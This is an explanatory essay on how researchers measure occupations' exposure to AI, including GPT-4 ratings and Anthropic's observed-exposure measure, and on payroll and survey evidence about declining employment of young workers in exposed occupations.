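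In the first paper, Handa and colleagues classified 57 percent of conversations as complementary and 43 percent as automation. These labels are based only on the conversation, because Anthropic can't see what users do outside the chat window. If a lawyer asks for a letter in one message and then spends an hour rewriting it, the conversation counts as automation. They acknowledge that the true share of complementary use may therefore be higher.

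The split between automation and complementary use also depends on the product. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that complementary use made up just over half of conversations on its chat site, while use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude was mostly automation. Its June report, Anthropic (2026), compares how people wrote blog posts in different products. The typical conversation in its chat and office products took 13 rounds, while the typical session in Claude Code, an agent built for programmers, had a single instruction. If more people switch to agents, the share of automation could rise even if they bring Claude the same kind of work.

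### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combine the 2023 scores with the usage records. Anthropic, where both work, published the report in March 2026. They call their measure observed exposure, and Mouchel and colleagues write it out as a formula. It takes four steps:

1. Drop every task that GPT-4 rated as not exposed in 2023.
2. Drop every task with fewer than 100 work-related uses of Claude in the samples, which date from August and November 2025.
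3. Give each remaining task a value between 0.5, if all the use is complementary, and 1, if all of it is automated.
4. Average the values over the occupation's tasks, with dropped tasks as zeros, in proportion to the time each task takes. Claude supplies the time estimates.

The paralegal's ten tasks take equal time, and seven of them are exposed. If three of the seven pass the threshold of 100 uses, and users automate two of these completely and do the third together with Claude, her observed exposure is (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.25, half her beta score of 0.5. If users automated all seven, it would be 0.7, higher than her beta score, because a software task gets full credit once people use Claude for it. Her other three tasks would stay at zero however often people used Claude for them. This rule has little effect so far, since only 3 percent of Claude use falls on tasks that the 2023 ratings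 ruled out.

The three most exposed occupations, with the exact figures that The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* gives from the report's chart, are:

| Occupation | Observed exposure |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% |

At the other end, 30 percent of workers are in occupations with a score of zero, among them cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

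A task passes the threshold at 100 uses, about 0.0025 percent of the traffic studied, and then counts in full or in half even if most programmers still do it by hand. The 75 percent for programmers therefore doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of their work. "Computer programmers" is a narrow category in US statistics, separate from the much larger group of software developers. For computing and mathematical occupations as a whole, observed exposure is 33 percent, compared with 94 percent on the theoretical measure.

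Programmers also published more usable training material than most professions, so their top ranking fits the idea that AI spreads fastest among the people whose work trained it. But data entry keyers rank almost as high, and a model can learn to copy figures into a form without their published work.

Among the quarter of workers most exposed on this measure, 17.4 percent had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of workers with zero exposure. The most exposed quarter also earned 47 percent more on average.

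Massenkoff and McCrory had to make judgement calls, such as how many uses are enough and how much less complementary use should count. They tried many alternatives, and the ranking of occupations hardly changed. They also compared their scores with forecasts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034 for every 10 additional points of observed exposure. The 2023 scores alone have no such relationship with the forecasts. This is modest support for their scores, since the forecasts are themselves guesses.

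Anthropic's scores use only its own records, so they leave out any use of rival chatbots, and changing the weighting can't fix that. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how useful Claude appears to be, and outsiders can't check its counts against the conversations. But it publishes the score for every task and occupation, so other researchers can test whether the scores predict anything.

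People who use Claude heavily think AI can do more of their work than observed exposure indicates. For its June report, Anthropic asked about 9,700 users what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers tended to be higher in occupations with higher observed exposure, but exceeded it throughout. An occupation's exposure score doesn't vary with workers' experience, but people with at least 15 years' experience gave a share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. Many said that AI lacked the judgement and knowledge of context that their jobs require.

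## What exposure scores leave out

Exposure scores, whether based on judgement or on records of use, don't show whose work the models learned from. Most studies of AI and employment sort workers by these scores, so they test only indirectly whether AI lowers demand for the experts whose work trained it.

### Exposure says nothing about supply

Occupations can be highly exposed without having supplied much training material, and vice versa. Nobody has measured how much each occupation supplied, so the columns below are rough guesses.

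| | Supplied a lot | Supplied little |
|---|---|---|
| High observed exposure | Computer programmers | Data entry keyers |
| Zero observed exposure | Cooks | Lifeguards |

Exposure scores don't measure how much of an occupation's work went into training the AI. Cooks have put a vast number of recipes online, but a language model trained on them can't cook. Programmers and data entry keyers are both exposed, though programmers have published far more of their work. If both lose jobs, a study that compares exposed with unexposed occupations can show that exposure is bad for workers, but not that programmers would have been safer had they published less.

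Comparing programmers with data entry keyers wouldn't show whether supplying training data reduces employment, because training data does so by raising exposure. Suppose programmers' own code and tests raised their exposure from 40 to 75 percent, and every 10 points of exposure lowers employment by 1 percent. Their own work then reduced their employment by about 3.5 percent. Data entry keyers with 75 percent exposure would lose the same share of jobs as programmers, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that supplying data made no difference. Researchers have tried to estimate the loss per 10 points, but nobody has estimated how much of an occupation's exposure comes from its own members' work.

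The official list of occupations, O*NET, also makes expert trainers hard to study. Lund and colleagues point out that it has no separate category for data workers, many of whom live in poorer countries. A lawyer who writes rubrics for Mercor is counted as a lawyer, if at all. If AI companies stopped buying rubrics, researchers would have no occupation in which to see the lost work.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closest to scoring supply. It scores 17,951 tasks by how easily a developer could train a model to do each one with reinforcement learning. A language model gives a zero to the 44 percent of tasks that need a physical body. It rates the others from 1 to 10 on eight questions, such as whether anyone can verify the result, whether software can easily simulate the setting, and whether the work leaves a product to grade. A task's score is the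 average of its ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. If drafting a motion averaged 5.5, its score would be (5.5 − 1) ÷ 9 × 100, or 50.

Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists score high on the 2023 ratings but low on this measure, because their results are hard to judge, their settings are hard to simulate or their work is partly physical. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on the 2023 ratings but high on this measure.

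This index shows where training data would be most useful to developers, but not which data they have bought or from whom. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also say that it doesn't predict net employment, which depends partly on whether the wages saved would pay for building the training exercises.

### Time saved is not demand lost

Suppose tax preparers and wedding-video editors each divide their time equally among their tasks, and AI halves the time needed for half of those tasks. Both occupations have an exposure score of 0.5, and both need a quarter fewer hours for each return or video. Most people who need a tax return already file one, so the price elasticity of demand might be 0.2. Many couples would like an edited video but can't afford one, so the elasticity might be 2. If customers get the full saving, demand for tax preparers falls by 21 percent and demand for video editors rises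 by 33 percent.

Scores based on use are just as easy to misread. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) treats Anthropic's value for a task as the share of that task Claude was doing in late 2025, but 100 uses are enough for a task to count.

Scores averaged by seniority can mislead too. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink matched their index to 94.5 million job records, average exposure was 37 for entry-level positions, 43 for mid-level ones and 34 for executives. But a first-year associate and a senior partner both get the score for lawyers, even though the associate does far more document review. Entry-level positions average lower than mid-level ones only because they are more often in occupations with low scores. The averages therefore can't show whether beginners are safer than their mid-career colleagues, or whether openings for newcomers are at particular risk.

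High exposure doesn't necessarily mean hardship. Manning and colleagues, cited by Lund and colleagues, found that people in highly exposed occupations tend to have more savings and more transferable skills, so they are relatively well placed to adapt. But small groups of highly exposed workers have few of these resources.

### Task lists leave out how tasks connect

Researchers score an occupation by adding up its tasks as if each were independent of the others. Eloundou and colleagues, who made the 2023 scores, warned that if this describes most work poorly, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

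The total does not capture the order of tasks. Suppose an insurance clerk handles each claim in five steps of 20 minutes, and AI can do three of them. Each time work comes back from the AI, she needs 10 minutes to check it. If the three steps are consecutive, she checks once and spends 50 minutes on the claim instead of 100. If they are the first, third and fifth steps, she checks three times and spends 70 minutes. The share of exposed steps is 60 percent in both cases. Lund and colleagues describe a similar model by Demirer and colleagues, in which AI takes over unbroken chains of steps and firms regroup the remaining steps into new jobs.

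A short task description can also leave out the steps that take the most time. Wan and colleagues use the example of a restaurant host taking reservations. A language model that rated the task against a list of AI abilities estimated that AI would save 80 to 100 percent of the time. When another model played the host and worked through the task step by step, the estimate fell to between 0 and 25 percent. Much of the work is phoning people and updating the restaurant's own list, which a chatbot can't do without access to the phone and the list.

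The step-by-step method puts the share of occupations with substantial savings on at least half of their tasks at 47 percent, and the list-based method puts it at 69 percent. The step-by-step estimates cover only chatbots, so an agent that could make the calls and edit the list would probably save the restaurant host much more. Physical work was the most common obstacle, but privacy rules and closed company systems also held back many tasks. A restaurant could remove the last two obstacles by giving the software access, without any improvement in AI.

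### Ratings go out of date

The 2023 raters imagined a chatbot that helps a worker go faster. AI companies now also measure how often an agent finishes the work alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that the company's researchers had handed to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. Agents finished an estimated 46 percent of them, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also gives the 46 percent figure. Success varied with the kind of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

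Researchers presumably hand over tasks they expect an agent to manage, so 46 percent is not the share of all research that AI can do. Either way, the 2023 scale couldn't capture the change. It gives a score of 1 both to a task that a chatbot helps someone finish in half the time and to a task that an agent finishes unattended, though the effect on hiring could be very different.

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues told seven newer models to assume a 2026 agent that can browse the web and operate office software. Six of them rated more tasks directly exposed than the 13.5 percent GPT-4 had in 2023. But GPT-4 had placed another 41 percent of tasks in the classes that need added software or image recognition, and the newer models placed only 12 to 24 percent there. They counted software that nobody had built yet much less often. The old scores are therefore too low for some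 work and probably too high for other work. The new ratings may also be too low, because the models are fairly small and had to judge what much larger ones can do.

### Ratings without evidence

GPT-4 rated the 2023 tasks without looking anything up or having to give reasons that others could check. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, tested how stable such ratings are. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1, with everything else the same, changed more than 20 percent of the ratings.

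They then gave the models news reports and research abstracts about AI, along with survey data on working conditions, and required them to reason through each task. Changing the temperature then altered fewer than 1.6 percent of the ratings. Stable ratings can still be wrong, so five people reviewed 200 cases in which the two methods disagreed. The majority preferred the evidence-based rating in 70 percent of cases and the other rating in 24 percent. This is fairly weak support, because the five were authors or members of their research group and often disagreed with each other. In their November paper, the researchers declined to use comparisons of this kind as evidence because they had selected the cases.

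The November results also suggest a smaller benefit than the May paper claimed. The added material lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31. It brought occupations' scores somewhat closer to actual Claude use, but it did not make the models better at identifying the tasks people use Claude for. The news reports, survey data and reasoning steps were always added together, so it is unclear which of them lowered the scores.

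The choice of AI model as rater can matter more than the temperature setting. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report a test by Yin and colleagues, who gave the 2023 instructions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on 57 to 73 percent of tasks, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across models. According to Lund and colleagues, the disagreements were largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

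Models may disagree about exposure partly because of the question they are asked. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked three models their eight narrower questions, the models' occupation scores correlated at about 0.97, and their averages were close (29, 29 and 33 out of 100). "Can a computer cheaply imitate this setting?" is probably easier to answer consistently than "Would AI halve the time?"

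Mouchel and colleagues argue against using the most capable commercial model as the rater, which some researchers favour because it should give the most accurate ratings of what AI can do. Outsiders can't audit its judgements, which matters when governments spend money on the basis of the scores. They also argue against replacing ratings with records of use, as others propose, because these records show what workers do with AI now and can badly understate what it could do in industries that are slow to adopt it.

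### Records of use come from one company

Wan and colleagues identified 7,159 tasks on which AI could save at least a quarter of the time, and 79 percent of these had little or no Claude use. One of the little-used tasks was architects' administration of construction contracts, where a model could summarise clauses and write up calls with contractors. Claude's usage records can't show whether architects do this work by hand or with another company's AI. Mouchel and colleagues expect the same problem with lawyers, who often use specialised legal services that don't appear in those records.

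Observed exposure also uses the 2023 ratings as a filter. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a hybrid measure like this can't serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. If a study finds that the 2023 scores agree with observed exposure, part of that agreement comes from the filter.

Mouchel and colleagues removed the built-in part by looking only at tasks that the 2023 ratings counted as exposed. When one of these tasks has substantial Claude use and another doesn't, the 2023 scores rank the used one higher only 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent by chance. The newer ratings rank it higher 64 to 67 percent of the time. The 2023 scores are good at separating office work from physical work, but they are little help in identifying which office tasks people have given to AI.

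Shares of use can also mislead because they depend on what else is counted. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* with a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Between June and August 2024, the share of comparisons that included a Claude model fell from 35 to 16 percent, mainly because new models had joined the site. Claude's win rate against the same opponents barely changed. Programming's share of Claude conversations could likewise fall because teachers signed up, even if programmers used Claude as much as ever.

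### How many workers change group

The weight given to tasks that need additional software also affects how many workers count as exposed under newer ratings. Mouchel and colleagues counted US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

| Weight on tasks that need added software or image recognition | 2023 scores | New ratings | New ratings fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
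| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Under the 2023 ratings, the number of exposed workers ranges from 5.5 to 74.1 million. The range is narrower under the newer ratings because fewer tasks fall in the disputed classes.

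Exposure scores also depend on the rating method. When Mouchel and colleagues added news reports, survey data and reasoning steps to the ratings fitted to Claude use, the scores of 136 of 923 occupations, with 19.8 million workers, dropped below 0.5, and none rose above it. Compared with the 2023 scores, the resulting index was at least 0.05 lower for about 600 occupations and at least 0.05 higher for about 66.

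| Occupation | 2023 score | New score, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The new scores aren't always more believable than the 2023 ones. The new score of 0.21 for court reporters seems low, since speech recognition can already transcribe a hearing, even if someone still has to attend and certify the record. An economist using the 2023 scores would put court reporters among the most exposed workers in the country, while one using the new scores would put them in the comparison group.

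Fitting the ratings to Claude use also shifts measured exposure towards high-paid workers, who work in the fields where Claude is popular. In the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7 percent with the 2023 scores to 0.5 percent with the fitted ones. In the highest-paid fifth, it rises from 34 to 38 percent. A retraining programme that chose its participants by the fitted scores would help almost nobody in low-paid work. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unfitted version for measuring what AI can do.

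### What exposed workers have in common

Exposed workers differ from others in ways that affect their jobs even without AI. They are better educated on average. Their tasks are mostly on a screen, so many can work from home, and employers who hired remote staff during the pandemic may later have found they had too many. Many work for technology companies, which often spend for years before they make a profit and so suffer when borrowing gets expensive. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the US central bank was raising its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by mid-2023.

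Suppose higher interest rates lead technology firms to cut 6 percent of their staff in every kind of job, while other employers cut nobody. If half of exposed workers are at technology firms but only a tenth of unexposed workers are, exposed employment falls by 3 percent and unexposed employment by 0.6 percent. Attributing the 2.4-point gap to AI would be wrong, because higher interest rates caused all the cuts.

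Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes a tracker called CAIT, which shows that unemployment insurance claims rose among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, held technology jobs or worked in San Francisco. CAIT's creators caution that other economic influences could explain the pattern. Researchers with payroll records can account for some of these influences by comparing workers at the same firm or with similar education.

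### The case for the scores

Even so, different scores mostly agree on the broad order of occupations. The rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the new ones fitted to Claude use is 0.91 across 923 occupations, where 1 would mean an identical order. All three models that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used put computing first, office work second and construction last. That broad agreement is nearly enough for a study that compares the most exposed fifth of workers with the least exposed fifth. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) repeated its employment analysis with five measures from four papers and got similar findings each time.

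The agreement weakens if tasks that need added software get no weight, and the rank correlation falls to 0.54. Lund and colleagues also cite Frank and colleagues, who found that scores from the past decade correlate only weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively. Five of the scores combined explained about 30 percent of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations, far more than a single score could.

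Some of this disagreement arises because the scores cover different technologies. Several of those that Frank and colleagues combined are older than ChatGPT. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rates automation more broadly, and its occupation scores correlate at only 0.41 with the 2023 scores. The correlation rises to 0.78 when it counts only the work suited to models like GPT-4.

The other defence of the 2023 scores is that they estimated potential, as Eloundou and colleagues said. Lund and colleagues call the scores signals, not forecasts, and put much of the blame on later studies that used them without repeating the warnings. That seems fair. Researchers can use the scores to decide where to look for effects on employment, but the scores are too uncertain to support a single figure for the number of exposed workers or a prediction about court reporters.

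### What a better measure would need

Some of the improvements would take fairly little work. In their May paper, Mouchel and colleagues ask for ratings that others can inspect and reproduce, that rest on outside evidence, and that researchers update as AI changes. Their system re-rates a task only when the best evidence about it changes, so updates take less work. Researchers could also report results for several raters and several weights, as the table of exposed workers does. Usage records from OpenAI, Google and specialised legal or medical services would fill many of the gaps in Claude's records. Separate scores for beginners and experienced workers would require new surveys, because O*NET describes occupations as a whole.

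None of this would show whose work trained the models. For that, researchers would need to know roughly how much material each occupation supplied and when developers first trained on it. Mercor and its competitors know how many hours they have paid for in each profession and could publish the totals without revealing their rubrics.

The purchase dates would be the most useful part. Suppose a lab bought thousands of rubrics from tax accountants in early 2026 and none from actuaries until 2027. Researchers could test whether the lab's models improved faster at tax work than at actuarial work in the meantime, and whether accounting firms that used those models then hired fewer people. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because the lab probably chose tax to meet customer demand. But it would connect the sale of a profession's data to later demand for its members, which exposure scores can't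 do.

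## Employment of young and experienced workers in exposed occupations

Researchers lack purchase dates for training data, so they mostly study AI's effect on employment by comparing occupations by exposure score. They have found that employment has fallen little among experienced workers, who produced most of the training material. Employment has fallen among people in their early twenties in exposed occupations, but economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

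### The payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses a sample of ADP's records to track employment month by month. The August 2026 revision uses data through June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms.

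The three Stanford economists sorted occupations into fifths by their 2023 exposure scores, as rated by GPT-4. Across all ages, they found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. The table scales their number in November 2022 to 100.

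| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| Other three fifths | 43 | 47 | +10% |
| Total | 100 | 98 | −2% |

If the exposed occupations had grown by 10 percent like the others, they would employ 63 of these workers instead of 51. This 19 percent shortfall is the study's headline figure. It was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. The youngest group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so its losses barely affect the total.

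The 19 percent is the gap between the two groups, not the share of jobs that disappeared. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a care worker lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other, so the comparison counts her twice. Suppose 4 of the 57 made such a move and nothing else changed. The exposed group would shrink by 7 percent and the other would grow by 9 percent, a gap of 15 percent, although just as many young people would have jobs.

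### Hiring, departures and pay

Since 2022, firms have hired less and fewer workers have left their jobs, at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, hiring fell further in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations, whereas mass dismissals would have raised them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the employment gap comes mainly from reduced hiring.

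The measure of departures includes people who quit, so it could hide a rise in dismissals. Fewer people quit in a weak job market. If quits fall from 20 to 14 per 100 workers while dismissals rise from 8 to 10, total departures fall from 28 to 24.

Other researchers have also found evidence of reduced hiring. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed (2026) attribute the drop mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, as new graduates do, and not to layoffs. Massenkoff and McCrory, who built the observed exposure measure at Anthropic, found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the result was only just statistically significant. They found no such drop among workers over 25.

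Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries followed similar paths across ages and levels of exposure, and starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship with exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. This is one of the few signs of harm to experienced workers in the payroll data. Base salary leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up more of the income in well-paid exposed occupations, so a larger loss could have gone unrecorded.

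### Automation and codified knowledge

If AI caused the decline, it should be largest where people use AI in place of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of Claude use, which divide conversations into automation and complementary use. Their comparison of occupations accounted for both measures and total use together. Where automation was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percent lower among workers aged 22 to 25 and about 4 percent lower among those aged 26 to 30. For workers over 35, the difference was around 1 percent. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but where it was higher, employment of workers over 40 grew about 2 percent more.

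This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern by age and type of use. This evidence still depends on Anthropic's labels, which are based only on the conversation.

The researchers also had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they rely on codified and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

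This fits the kind of data AI developers collected first. Pre-training gave the models mostly codified knowledge, much of which new graduates have also just studied. Young workers would then lose most because their main qualification overlaps most with the training data.

However, the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant when the researchers control for how many workers in an occupation have degrees. The result for tacit knowledge among experienced workers remains significant.

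### Education as a rival explanation

The share of workers with a degree also makes a large difference to the main estimate. The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms that were in ADP's records from 2018 onwards.

| What the comparison takes into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
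| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of an estimate. With all three factors included, that range runs from a 19-point gap to a small advantage for exposed occupations.

Whether the study should adjust for education depends on why the job market for graduates has worsened. If the pandemic left students less well prepared and employers responded by hiring fewer graduates of every kind, exposed occupations would lose young workers because they employ many graduates. The larger estimate, made without the adjustment, would then include losses that AI did not cause. But if firms hire fewer junior accountants because AI can do what accounting courses teach, adjusting for education would hide much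 of AI's effect, because it compares accountants mainly with other graduates whom AI affects in the same way.

The effects of AI exposure and a weak graduate job market are hard to separate in these data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees. The most exposed of these lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and the difference extended to workers up to age 30. Bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are among the exposed jobs that don't usually require a degree, so trouble in the graduate market can't be the whole explanation. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, however, young people's employment fell overall, with much less difference by exposure. Something seems to be hurting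 young graduates in general, and AI could explain anywhere from a small part of the decline to most of it.

### Why a hiring slowdown hits the youngest group hardest

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the age pattern could arise without AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in whether the public blames AI for unemployment. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, it hires and dismisses nobody. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25 percent because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues replace the workers who age out.

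A general hiring slowdown could also open a gap in young workers' employment between occupations. Suppose people join one occupation at 22, after a degree, and another at 18, after leaving school. If both stop hiring for a year, the graduate occupation loses a quarter of its workers aged 22 to 25, while the other loses none because its 21-year-olds turn 22. Exposed occupations more often require degrees, so an equal slowdown everywhere would look like an AI effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that hiring has slowed generally, which hurts young people in every industry.

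Ageing probably makes the gap larger, but it doesn't seem to account for all of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where ageing should have less effect. They also found that firms had cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs below the level needed to keep the group at a steady size, but hadn't done so for other workers.

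### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet's main objection is that firms could hardly have replaced junior staff with AI on a national scale in the half year after ChatGPT's release. Almost half of the decline in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT's programming interface to other companies only in March, and it did not launch a version for large businesses until August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

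Job advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise, and fell for the rest of the year. Advertisements for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the decline to interest rates because they consider information, finance, and professional and technical services especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

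Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reached a similar conclusion from monthly unemployment insurance records. Workers in exposed occupations are usually much less likely than others to claim unemployment benefits. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, as the central bank raised interest rates. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster. Once the researchers allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

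Frank and colleagues also studied the careers of about 10.6 million people through LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less successful than earlier classes at getting the most exposed jobs, and this started before ChatGPT's release. They were also less successful at getting well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a weak job market for graduates. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills found their first jobs slightly faster than others. This is weak evidence against the idea that codified knowledge has lost its value, because the effect was small and students who chose those courses may have differed from others in other ways.

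In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen responded in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* to the argument that interest rates explain the decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. They reported that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction is their main example of a sensitive occupation with little exposure. Their measure comes from the period before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies. After they controlled for changes in each firm's total workforce, the decline for young exposed workers became significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

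The August revision adds a comparison with the years before the pandemic. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, bringing relative employment roughly back to its starting level by November 2022. The other 17 points have come since then, so a simple return to normal does not account for them. The decline also continued after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall.

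In an October update, Frank and colleagues reply that the gap's gradual widening fits a problem that began before ChatGPT, and that the weaker result after adjusting for education fits their evidence on graduates. Both sides now accept that other forces caused some of the early decline. For the period since 2024, the payroll data deserve more weight than the unemployment claims data, which end in October 2025 and largely miss graduates who have never had a job. AI is a more plausible cause in those years, when firms had better models and more time to reorganise. But lasting effects of pandemic schooling or remote work could also have kept the gap widening.

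### Whether other records agree

ADP's sample has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the US economy as a whole, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared its results with those from the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. At ADP's firms, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

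| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, survey | Gap, ADP | Gap, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 34% | 22% | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where many of the people who supplied training data work. They differ for schools, hospitals and government offices, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. The Census Bureau changed the survey's weighting in 2024, but counting respondents without weights widens the overall gap only to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. The national effect is therefore probably well below 19 percent, even if that figure is about right for the firms in ADP's sample.

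Government employment records show a larger decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state using data that link employers to their workers. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industries, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce had shrunk. For example, at a rate of 30 hires a year per 100 young workers, an industry whose young workforce falls from 100 to 88 hires about 26 people a year instead of 30.

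Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, which could suggest that AI was responsible, but Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that firms couldn't have reacted so fast. Some of Tucker's comparisons also show trends shifting earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Hiring in exposed occupations could still have fallen if graduates found other work.

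### Firms that adopted generative AI

Exposure scores don't show which employers use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) counts a firm as an adopter if it has posted at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms were adopters by this measure. They made up 3.7 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the employees.

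Using LinkedIn résumés, the researchers compared junior and senior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. Junior employment moved in parallel at both until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing. The decline in junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring. Adopters lost fewer juniors than other firms did and promoted slightly more of them.

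Job advertisements suggest why. After 2022, firms that adopted AI listed fewer highly exposed tasks in their advertisements for junior posts, relative to other firms, with no similar change for senior posts. The difference was only marginally significant. Hosseini and Lichtinger also looked for tasks moving from senior to junior staff and found none. If AI helped beginners do what used to need an expert, as their work on barriers to entry suggests it could, some of those tasks should have appeared in junior advertisements.

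One proposed explanation for the early timing of the fall is that firms cut hiring in 2023 because they expected AI to do the work later, and not hiring a graduate is cheaper than hiring and then dismissing her. In that case, the fall could partly reverse if firms overestimated AI.

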